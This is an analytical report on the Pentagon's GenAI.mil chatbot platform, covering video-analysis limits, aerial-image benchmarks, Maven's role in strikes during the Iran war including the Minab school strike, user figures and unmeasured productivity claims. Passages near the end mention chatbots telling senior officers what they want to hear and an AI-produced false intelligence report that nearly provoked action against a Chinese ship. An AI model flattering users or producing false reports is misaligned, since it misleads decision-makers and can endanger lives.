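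These figures apply to developers who connect to Gemini directly, and GenAI.mil's settings may differ. The site may not have accepted video at first, since the Marine Corps' January list of its functions mentions only PDF, Word and plain-text files. By March the Pentagon was promoting AI assistants that could turn unclassified images into memos, which suggests that GenAI.mil could handle images by then but doesn't show whether it could handle video.

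Sampling also discards most of the recording. If a camera films 30 frames a second, the system keeps only one of them. A vehicle moving at 54 kilometres an hour travels 15 metres between samples, about three car lengths. That gap hardly matters for judging whether a road is busy, but an analyst could lose track of a vehicle that turns off behind a building, or may not be able to tell which of two similar cars went where after they pass each other at a junction.

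Suppose a convoy of identical trucks drives at that speed, with 15 metres from one front bumper to the next. Between samples, each truck moves exactly into the place of the one ahead. If the camera shows only the middle of the convoy, the trucks could appear to be parked. Google warns that fast action may lose detail at one frame a second.

Developers can raise the sampling rate. At ten frames a second, the vehicle moves only 1.5 metres between samples. But an hour of video then takes 2.52 million tokens at the default setting, so the model could process only about 25 minutes at once. High rates therefore suit short clips that someone has already picked out.

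Some newer Gemini models have an "agentic" mode that does part of this picking. The model scans the video, selects the parts that seem relevant to the question and loads them at a higher frame rate or resolution. Google says this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and improves quality by about 7%. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the mode's intended uses include finding split-second events and counting objects over time. The mode makes the one-second gap less of a problem, but only if the model selects the right moments and GenAI.mil offers a model that has it.

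Small objects are hard to see even in the frames the system keeps. A full high-definition frame has about two million pixels. Spread evenly over 70 tokens, that is roughly 30,000 pixels per token, or a square about 170 pixels wide. At the high setting, the square is still about 86 pixels wide. These are rough averages, but a truck filmed from high altitude may be only a few pixels across. Google recommends the default setting for describing general action and the high setting for reading dense text or seeing small details.

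### What tests on aerial images have found

*The Gap Is in the Geometry* (Angelidis, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 67 papers, most of them on images and video from drones, aircraft and satellites. Some of the papers tested general-purpose models that, like Gemini, answer questions about pictures. Others tested specialised programs that only detect or follow objects.

To compare tests of different difficulty, the researchers placed each general model on a scale from chance to human performance:

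score = (model's accuracy − chance) ÷ (human accuracy − chance)

If guessing gets 25% of the answers right, people get 85% and a model gets 55%, the model scores (55 − 25) ÷ (85 − 25) = 0.5, halfway from guessing to human level.

One of the tests, AirCopBench, tested 24 models on 13 kinds of question about pictures that several drones took at the same moment. Results on this and other tests varied greatly by task.

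| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Describing | What is happening in this scene? | The median general model scored 0.55 on AirCopBench |
| Counting | How many trucks are in the yard? | The median general model scored 0.11 on AirCopBench |
| Locating | Which speck is the white truck? | On tiny targets, leading general models scored 0.95 to 6 out of 100, against 33.1 for a specialised program |
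| Tracking | Where did the truck go? | Over long periods, 41 specialised programs kept a median of 34% of their accuracy |
| Identifying | Is this the same person as before? | With the drone at 120 metres instead of 15, specialised programs kept a median of 65% of their accuracy |

A model can therefore write a sensible description of a depot and get the number of trucks wrong. The fluent description may make the wrong number more convincing. The result for locating objects is somewhat unfair to the general models, because they drew boxes and the scoring rewarded exact outlines, but that explains only part of the gap.

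The best models did better than the median. On AirCopBench, the top score for perception (recognising objects and describing scenes) was 0.70. Top scores for spatial reasoning, matching different drones' views and some other skills ranged from 0.73 to human level, though each was based on only one to three tasks. The best openly available model was still 19 points behind people overall. In three other recent tests, the gap was 25 to 52 points.

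Detection programs were often less accurate on footage filmed from higher up. On one set of drone footage, they kept a median of 27% of their low-altitude accuracy score at high altitude. But on footage of people and boats at sea, the highest band of altitudes was the easiest, perhaps because the camera angle and the objects in view also changed. Across 19 comparisons of easier and harder filming conditions, accuracy was lower in the harder conditions in 315 of 318 cases.

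Systems also made errors when they had to follow changes over time. Lowering the frame rate made 13 of 14 tracking programs perform worse, which suggests that sampling video once a second could cause errors. On a drone test that asked about the order of a sequence, the median general model scored 0.04, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did worse than guessing when it had to count changes between satellite pictures of the same place.

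These results are less conclusive for the models now on GenAI.mil, because several of the tested models are old by AI standards and none of the studies tested GenAI.mil itself. Angelidis and colleagues found that making a model ten times larger added a median of only 3.4 points on the peer-reviewed aerial tests, but they compared sizes within one family of models. A new generation also brings better training, so it may improve by much more.

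Training on drone pictures raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 25.9% to 75.3% on AirCopBench's counting questions, but only from 25.9% to 33.3% on questions about the drone's own position and angle. A military could presumably get similar gains by training a model on its own footage, but that is a larger project than opening a general chatbot to three million people.

Gemini may already be good enough for everyday work. An engineer with 200 photographs of storm damage could ask it to draft captions and then correct them. But choosing a target requires an exact position, a reliable count of the people nearby, and knowledge of what a building is used for today, which the picture may not show.

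### Which video the site may hold

The site's Impact Level 5 clearance could cover pictures of damage to a base, footage of some training exercises, and commercial satellite images, but not secret material.

The classification of drone video depends on what the footage shows and what it would reveal about the mission or the camera. Footage from surveillance and combat missions usually starts out secret, though the Pentagon sometimes clears short clips for release. The Decoder reported that Maven drew on classified satellite and surveillance feeds in the Iran war. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster citing Wired, Claude ran inside Maven's software at Impact Level 6, the grade for secret data.

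Claude was previously the only AI model allowed on the Pentagon's classified network, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). The Pentagon's agreements of 1 May 2026 opened such networks to Google and seven other companies. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the newspaper that access to such systems was "long overdue".

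This removed the strongest objection to Hegseth's claim, that Gemini could not legally be used on the video that matters most. But permission alone does not connect a model to a drone feed or an archive, and in September the wider rollout was still to come. Moving a model to a secret network also does not make it better at tasks such as counting trucks.

### Maven was built for targeting

The US military already had a separate system, Maven, for analysing video and images. Maven's performance in 2026 does not show how well GenAI.mil handles video.

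The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to analyse its intelligence images and video with computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures. The current version, the Maven Smart System, is a targeting and intelligence platform that Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract, according to Air Force Times. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) describes how the system combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the system a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding.

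Maven also helps staff plan a strike after a target is found. They can click and drag items in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

The military used Maven heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said it identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and had settled into a pace of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Hudson, linking to Reuters, wrote that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

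These figures show how fast the campaign moved and how widely the military used Maven, but not how often Maven was right. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on its performance, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted in March that Maven's exact role was unclear.

Reports on Claude's role in the campaign also differ. The Washington Post reported that Maven and Claude together had suggested hundreds of targets and given precise locations for them. The Decoder later put the number at roughly 1,000 on the first day, which is close to the number of targets that American forces struck. The two figures are easy to confuse, but suggesting a target and striking it are separate steps. Defense One (2026) warned against treating Claude as the whole system, since it is one part of Maven.

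Claude's role is still the closest precedent for using a commercial language model in combat. Claude relied on Palantir's software and live classified data, neither of which GenAI.mil had at launch. Hegseth told a Senate committee at the end of April that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Early reports put the total at 175 or more. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility as of September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), although American officials had told reporters that an investigation found the United States responsible.

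The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that the building had once belonged to a military complex and was on an American target list. By then it had been a school for years and had its own website. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. But according to Semafor, a reviewer who had only old information and did not compare recent pictures with earlier ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

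An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that staff missed the analyst's note because the military's computer systems did not share information. Egypt Independent reported in July that investigators had sent their findings in April to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. An official told the outlet that the failures went back years.

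How much AI contributed is in dispute. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. When reporters asked whether AI had a role, Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment during the investigation. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) also held the institution responsible. She compared Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. The first happened before Maven existed, which shows that the military could make such a mistake without AI, but does not rule out AI as part of the cause in Minab.

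In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had found that old intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A French technology site, crediting Bloomberg, covered the same findings in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. Its headline presents Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike, but its summary, which is closer to the reported findings, lists "excessive use" of Maven as one cause among several.

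Palantir's denial and the investigators' reported conclusion could both be true. Software can work as designed and still pass an out-of-date record to planners who trust it too readily. The failure would then lie in the data and in how people used the system. Outsiders know about the investigation only through press reports, so they cannot judge how much each cause mattered.

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia for Airwars and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. According to the article's headline, harm increased when the military introduced AI. The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

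The Yeshiva World reported that after Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence. Software that compares new satellite pictures with old ones could catch a wall or an entrance that a hurried planner would miss. But general-purpose models have done badly in tests of detecting change over time, so a person would still need to look at the pictures.

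## What use of GenAI.mil has shown so far

By September 2026 more than half of the Pentagon's workforce had used GenAI.mil, but the Pentagon had published no measurement showing that the site helped American forces fight better. Three days after the launch, the U.S. Army wrote that "there are no algorithms in foxholes – yet". It described GenAI.mil as part of an effort to streamline the organisation's processes and said AI's effect on front-line soldiers and commanders was "still taking shape". Officials have since released many user counts and a few estimates of time saved, but very little about accuracy.

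### The user figures

The earliest figures are for unique users, meaning anyone who has used the site at least once, so the total can only rise. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop on 2 February that there had been 1.1 million. The total had reached 1.2 million in April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). The CDAO (2026) put it at over 1.6 million on 23 June, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million on 2 July.

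The total then seemed to stop growing. Quiroz-Gutierrez still gave it as 1.7 million on 1 September, as did James Mazol, Emil Michael's deputy, at a conference on 22 September. According to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026), Mazol described about half a million of these users as "power users", who seem to use generative AI "pretty much every day" in their jobs. That is about one in six of the three million people with access. Mazol did not explain how the department identifies them.

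Within two days, Graham reported a figure of more than two million weekly users from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The number of people who use the site in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used it, so two million a week and 1.7 million in total can't both be current counts of individual users. Mazol probably repeated a total from July, before ChatGPT and Grok arrived and attracted new users. The weekly figure may also count people twice if they used two of the models.

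In June, Michael told the Hudson Institute that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Eleven days later, the CDAO's count of everyone who had ever used GenAI.mil was only slightly higher. If both figures were right, more than nine in ten people who had tried the site were using it daily, and two-thirds of those daily users must have stopped doing so by September. Michael more likely meant 1.5 million users in total.

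The number of prompts (the questions and instructions that users type) also suggests lighter use. In June, Hegseth cited more than 1.3 million unique users and 77 million prompts, according to Google's sponsored article for AFCEA. That is about 59 prompts per user in six months, or one every three days. Many users joined late, so the average understates how often they used the site after joining. The user count may also have been out of date, since CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) had already reported 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts in May.

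Of these figures, only the unique-user totals from February to July can be compared with one another, and they count how many people have tried the site, not how many rely on it. A graph of all the figures would rise from 1.1 million in February to 1.5 million in June, fall to half a million in September and quadruple within two days, even though actual use may have grown steadily.

The starting point of 80,000 users is also misleading. Mazol said that 80,000 people were using generative AI of any kind when the second Trump administration took office, on what he called "homebrew" tools such as those from the Air Force's research laboratory. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) treats the figure as GenAI.mil's audience at launch and attributes the later growth to the arrival of Gemini, which was on the site from the first day. The increase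 since the administration took office is still very large, though the older tools were open to a limited number of users and GenAI.mil was open to everyone.

Staff also had little choice of platform. Hegseth had ordered everyone to log in, the Navy had made GenAI.mil mandatory, and the Air Force was shutting down NIPRGPT. In June the CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto GenAI.mil, so anyone using it to look up a regulation had to visit the site. Jacob Glassman, a science official in Michael's office, told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. People can satisfy an order by logging in once, so the half-million power users are better evidence of usefulness than the larger totals.

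Heavy use also worries Cameron Stanley, who runs the CDAO. He said at the September conference that "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me", mainly because neither the Pentagon nor the industry has enough computing capacity. He wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each job. A department that rewards adoption for its own sake will find that hard, because using a large model to write a short email also counts as adoption.

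### Grok and ChatGPT arrived in August

Hegseth said on 12 January that Grok would go live on GenAI.mil later that month. It arrived seven months late, on 31 August, together with ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude until the dispute over the company's limits on military use.

ChatGPT took almost as long to arrive. The department and OpenAI both announced it on 9 February. OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), described the site as "used by 3 million" personnel, but that was the number with access. The department had counted just over a million users by then. In June, OpenAI expected a debut in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). The debut was then delayed another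 two months.

*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's arrival followed months of security testing. Testing is a good reason for a delay, especially after senators had asked what checks the Pentagon was making on Grok, but a delay of months is hard to reconcile with the January strategy, which called for new models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash appeared on GenAI.mil the day it was released publicly, according to Jonathan Hudgins, the Google manager quoted in the AFCEA article. However, Google was updating a product on a system the Pentagon had already approved, while the other two companies were bringing in new ones.

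Grok was almost certainly not yet available on GenAI.mil around the beginning of February, when MeriTalk's Perez wrote that the platform "currently offers" Gemini and xAI for Government. On 2 February DefenseScoop described xAI's product as still to come, and in April it was still reporting plans to integrate Grok. Lopez, writing for the Pentagon's own news service, dated the launch of both Grok and ChatGPT to 31 August. Perez gave no source and may have mistaken the product's announcement for its release.

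The same mistake appeared again in the spring. *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) listed both xAI's product and ChatGPT as available on 21 May. The Next Web also listed both as available in June, when OpenAI was still promising ChatGPT for July. The Pentagon could have let a small group test Grok earlier without announcing it, but none of these reports mentions a trial.

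When the new models arrived, the department recommended them for ordinary work. It promised "immediate productivity gains" from Grok for Government, with saved projects and reusable instructions for passing on an office's knowledge. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms. Lopez suggested users could now get "a first, second and third opinion". That may help them notice a mistake when the models disagree, but all three can make the same error, so an officer would still need to check the original document.

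### Documented uses and what anyone measured

The most precise figure for time saved comes from Michael, who said AI cut a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. The figure may not describe a real report, because in the full quotation he was imitating employees discovering what the software could do, from "Oh my god, I could write a job description" to loading the papers for an annual report. He did not name a report or say who had timed the work or how long people then spent correcting the draft.

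Glassman described an actual report, also unnamed. The team writing it had lost staff, so he told them to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could. About a week later they told him it was "the best report we've written in the past five years". That is encouraging, but the team was judging its own work, and Glassman didn't compare hours or errors or say what Congress thought of the report.

Glassman's story also complicates the Pentagon's argument that AI moves effort from paperwork to fighting. He said the department had lost "some really, really good people" through a programme that encouraged staff to resign, and the war with Iran had added to the remaining staff's work. In this case the software made up for missing staff, which helps a short-staffed office but doesn't free anyone to support troops.

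The Pentagon's work with combat units comes closer to a military use. In May the CDAO set up the GenAI.mil Task Force as a 180-day pilot to bring AI into units' "live mission workflows" and support battlefield decisions. In July Collins reported the Pentagon's claim that workflows at the 82nd Airborne Division and XVIII Airborne Corps had been cut "from days to minutes", but the claim doesn't include an error rate. If the pilot began when it was announced, it would have ended in mid-November, a natural time to publish results.

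DefenseScoop reported that the Maven tools used by the 82nd's intelligence battalion date from October 2025, two months before GenAI.mil opened. Even if measurements showed the division preparing faster for deployment, an outsider could not tell which system caused the improvement.

The CDAO made the broadest claim in its June announcement about GAMECHANGER. It wrote that GenAI.mil was "cutting many tasks from months to days", but named none of them. It also credited GAMECHANGER with cutting research from months to hours, but that saving came from a search engine that existed before it moved to GenAI.mil.

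Two Army accounts give better detail, although neither names GenAI.mil as the tool. Moore reports that Lieutenant Colonel Crystal Hines, the 1st Armored Division's chief logistics officer, estimated that AI drafts save her team about five days in preparing orders. The division's personnel staff also used AI to study thousands of pay records and find the three most common problems, then wrote a one-page guide for commanders on how to fix them. The staff expect this to prevent pay problems. The division could check by counting complaints before and after, but the article gives no such count.

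Of these accounts, only the one that captains from the 101st Airborne Division wrote for the Modern War Institute describes specific mistakes.

| Use | Time saved | Accuracy | Military result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael's report to Congress | 200 hours to five, as an illustration | Not stated | None claimed | Michael |
| Glassman's report to Congress | Not stated | "Best report" in five years | None claimed | The team that wrote it |
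| 82nd Airborne Division and XVIII Airborne Corps | "From days to minutes" | Not stated | Not stated | The Pentagon |
| "Many tasks" across the department | "From months to days" | Not stated | Not stated | The CDAO |
| 1st Armored Division's orders (tool not named) | About five days | Staff check the drafts, with no error count | Not measured | The division's logistics chief |
| Orders by a brigade of the 101st (tools not named) | Three orders in about 23 hours each, with no comparison group | Examples of errors, but no rate | None, since it was an exercise | The officers who used the tools |

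Every assessment in the table comes from a user or an official promoting the technology. These people know the work well but can misjudge their own speed. In 2025 the research organisation METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks, with and without AI. Afterwards the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with AI. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. The programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to time military staff before accepting a figure such as five days.

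Glassman told DefenseScoop that there wouldn't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, just as it is hard to measure what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. Gains are hard to measure across the whole department, where many things change at once, but much easier to measure on a single task. The Pentagon could give several staffs the same kind of order, let half of them use GenAI.mil, and ask assessors who don't know which staffs used it to count the hours and mistakes. In his strategy, Hegseth had told the CDAO to measure the effect of AI systems on missions as well as how much people used them.

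The department has treated adoption as a result. In February, the War Department's release *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* described the platform as "already accelerating operational tempo" and sharpening its users' "decision superiority". The only figures in the release are the number of users and an uptime of 100%, meaning that the site had never been unavailable, which the release calls "proven reliability". Uptime does not measure whether the answers are correct, and The Next Web noted in June that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or assessment of the quality of GenAI.mil's output.

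Michael made a more modest claim that month. Asked about the risk of mistakes, he said there were "guardrails" and compared the rules for AI with those for a web browser. He added that "at this level" he was talking about "the average employee" and not about the warfighters in Central Command, which was then directing the war with Iran. The comparison understates the danger, because a chatbot writes a new document in the user's name, while a search engine leads to one someone else wrote. But his remark about the average employee fairly describes who was using GenAI.mil, and it makes a battlefield result by June seem unlikely.

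In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that American forces had prepared that spring to act against a Chinese ship because of a false report produced with AI. The episode reportedly "almost started a war". It probably did not involve GenAI.mil. The chatbot is unidentified, but it drew on secret signals intelligence, according to Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, and the Pentagon had cleared GenAI.mil only for unclassified information.

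### Better work from the best staff, worse from the worst

Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, argued in Small Wars Journal in January that GenAI.mil would make "the best of us better" and "the worst of us worse". He estimated that ChatGPT can get a document from nothing to 70% finished in a few seconds, but thought it most useful for raising one from 95% to 100%. Someone has to produce the 95% version first, and the last step requires knowledge of the subject, a clear purpose and skill in writing prompts. The tool can therefore help careful officers polish good work, but it also lets careless ones stop at 70%.

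Burke was especially concerned about leadership. Officers already use chatbots for evaluations, awards and counselling, the formal feedback they owe their subordinates. He admitted that officers often did this badly without AI. His own first award in the Army arrived two years late and had clearly been written for someone else, with his name swapped in. Still, he thought some soldiers would prefer no feedback to a chatbot's, even if it was correct, because an officer who hands the task to a chatbot shows them that they are not a priority.

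Burke also expected the risk to grow with rank. Chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, and senior officers already have few people around them who will disagree. A general's bad idea also affects many more people than a badly written memo does. Burke cited Major General Hank Taylor, the top Army officer in South Korea, who said that "Chat and I are really close lately" and encouraged his subordinates to use it for personal decisions.

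The percentages are Burke's own rule of thumb, and most of his other evidence is second-hand. He mentioned complaints about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves someone else to correct it. Researchers from Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp popularised the word in 2025 with a survey of 1,150 American employees, 40% of whom said they had received some in the previous month. This supports his worry about careless users, but the researchers asked for people's opinions of colleagues' work and did not test whether it was worse than before.

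The best-known study of the question found almost the opposite of what Burke predicted, with AI narrowing the gap between less and more skilled workers. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published results for more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose company gave them an AI assistant. The workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled improved in both speed and quality, while the best became slightly faster but their quality fell a little.

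Differences between customer support and staff work may explain this. In customer support, the same problems recur, the assistant had learned from the company's own conversations, and a customer soon complains if an answer doesn't work. An officer writing a plan may face a problem new to the office, and a mistake may not show until a unit tries to carry out the plan. GenAI.mil probably helps weaker staff with routine letters and forms, as the study would suggest. Burke's prediction is more convincing for work that only an expert can check.

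The captains' experience at Fort Polk supports that narrower version, because only section chiefs who refused to trust polished output caught the AI's errors. The captains concluded that a brigade needs a single authoritative copy of each document and named people to check it, and that a brigade that adopts AI without these "is worse off than one that does not adopt at all". They could not compare their brigade with a less disciplined one, so this conclusion is a professional judgement.

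Burke's remedy was voluntary training, with rewards such as promotion points for junior soldiers, because he disliked the idea of another compulsory course. There seems to be demand for training. In June, Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up and that there was still a waiting list. He counted 1.5 million users at the time, so about one in thirty had enrolled, though his figure may leave out others who took the free online lessons.
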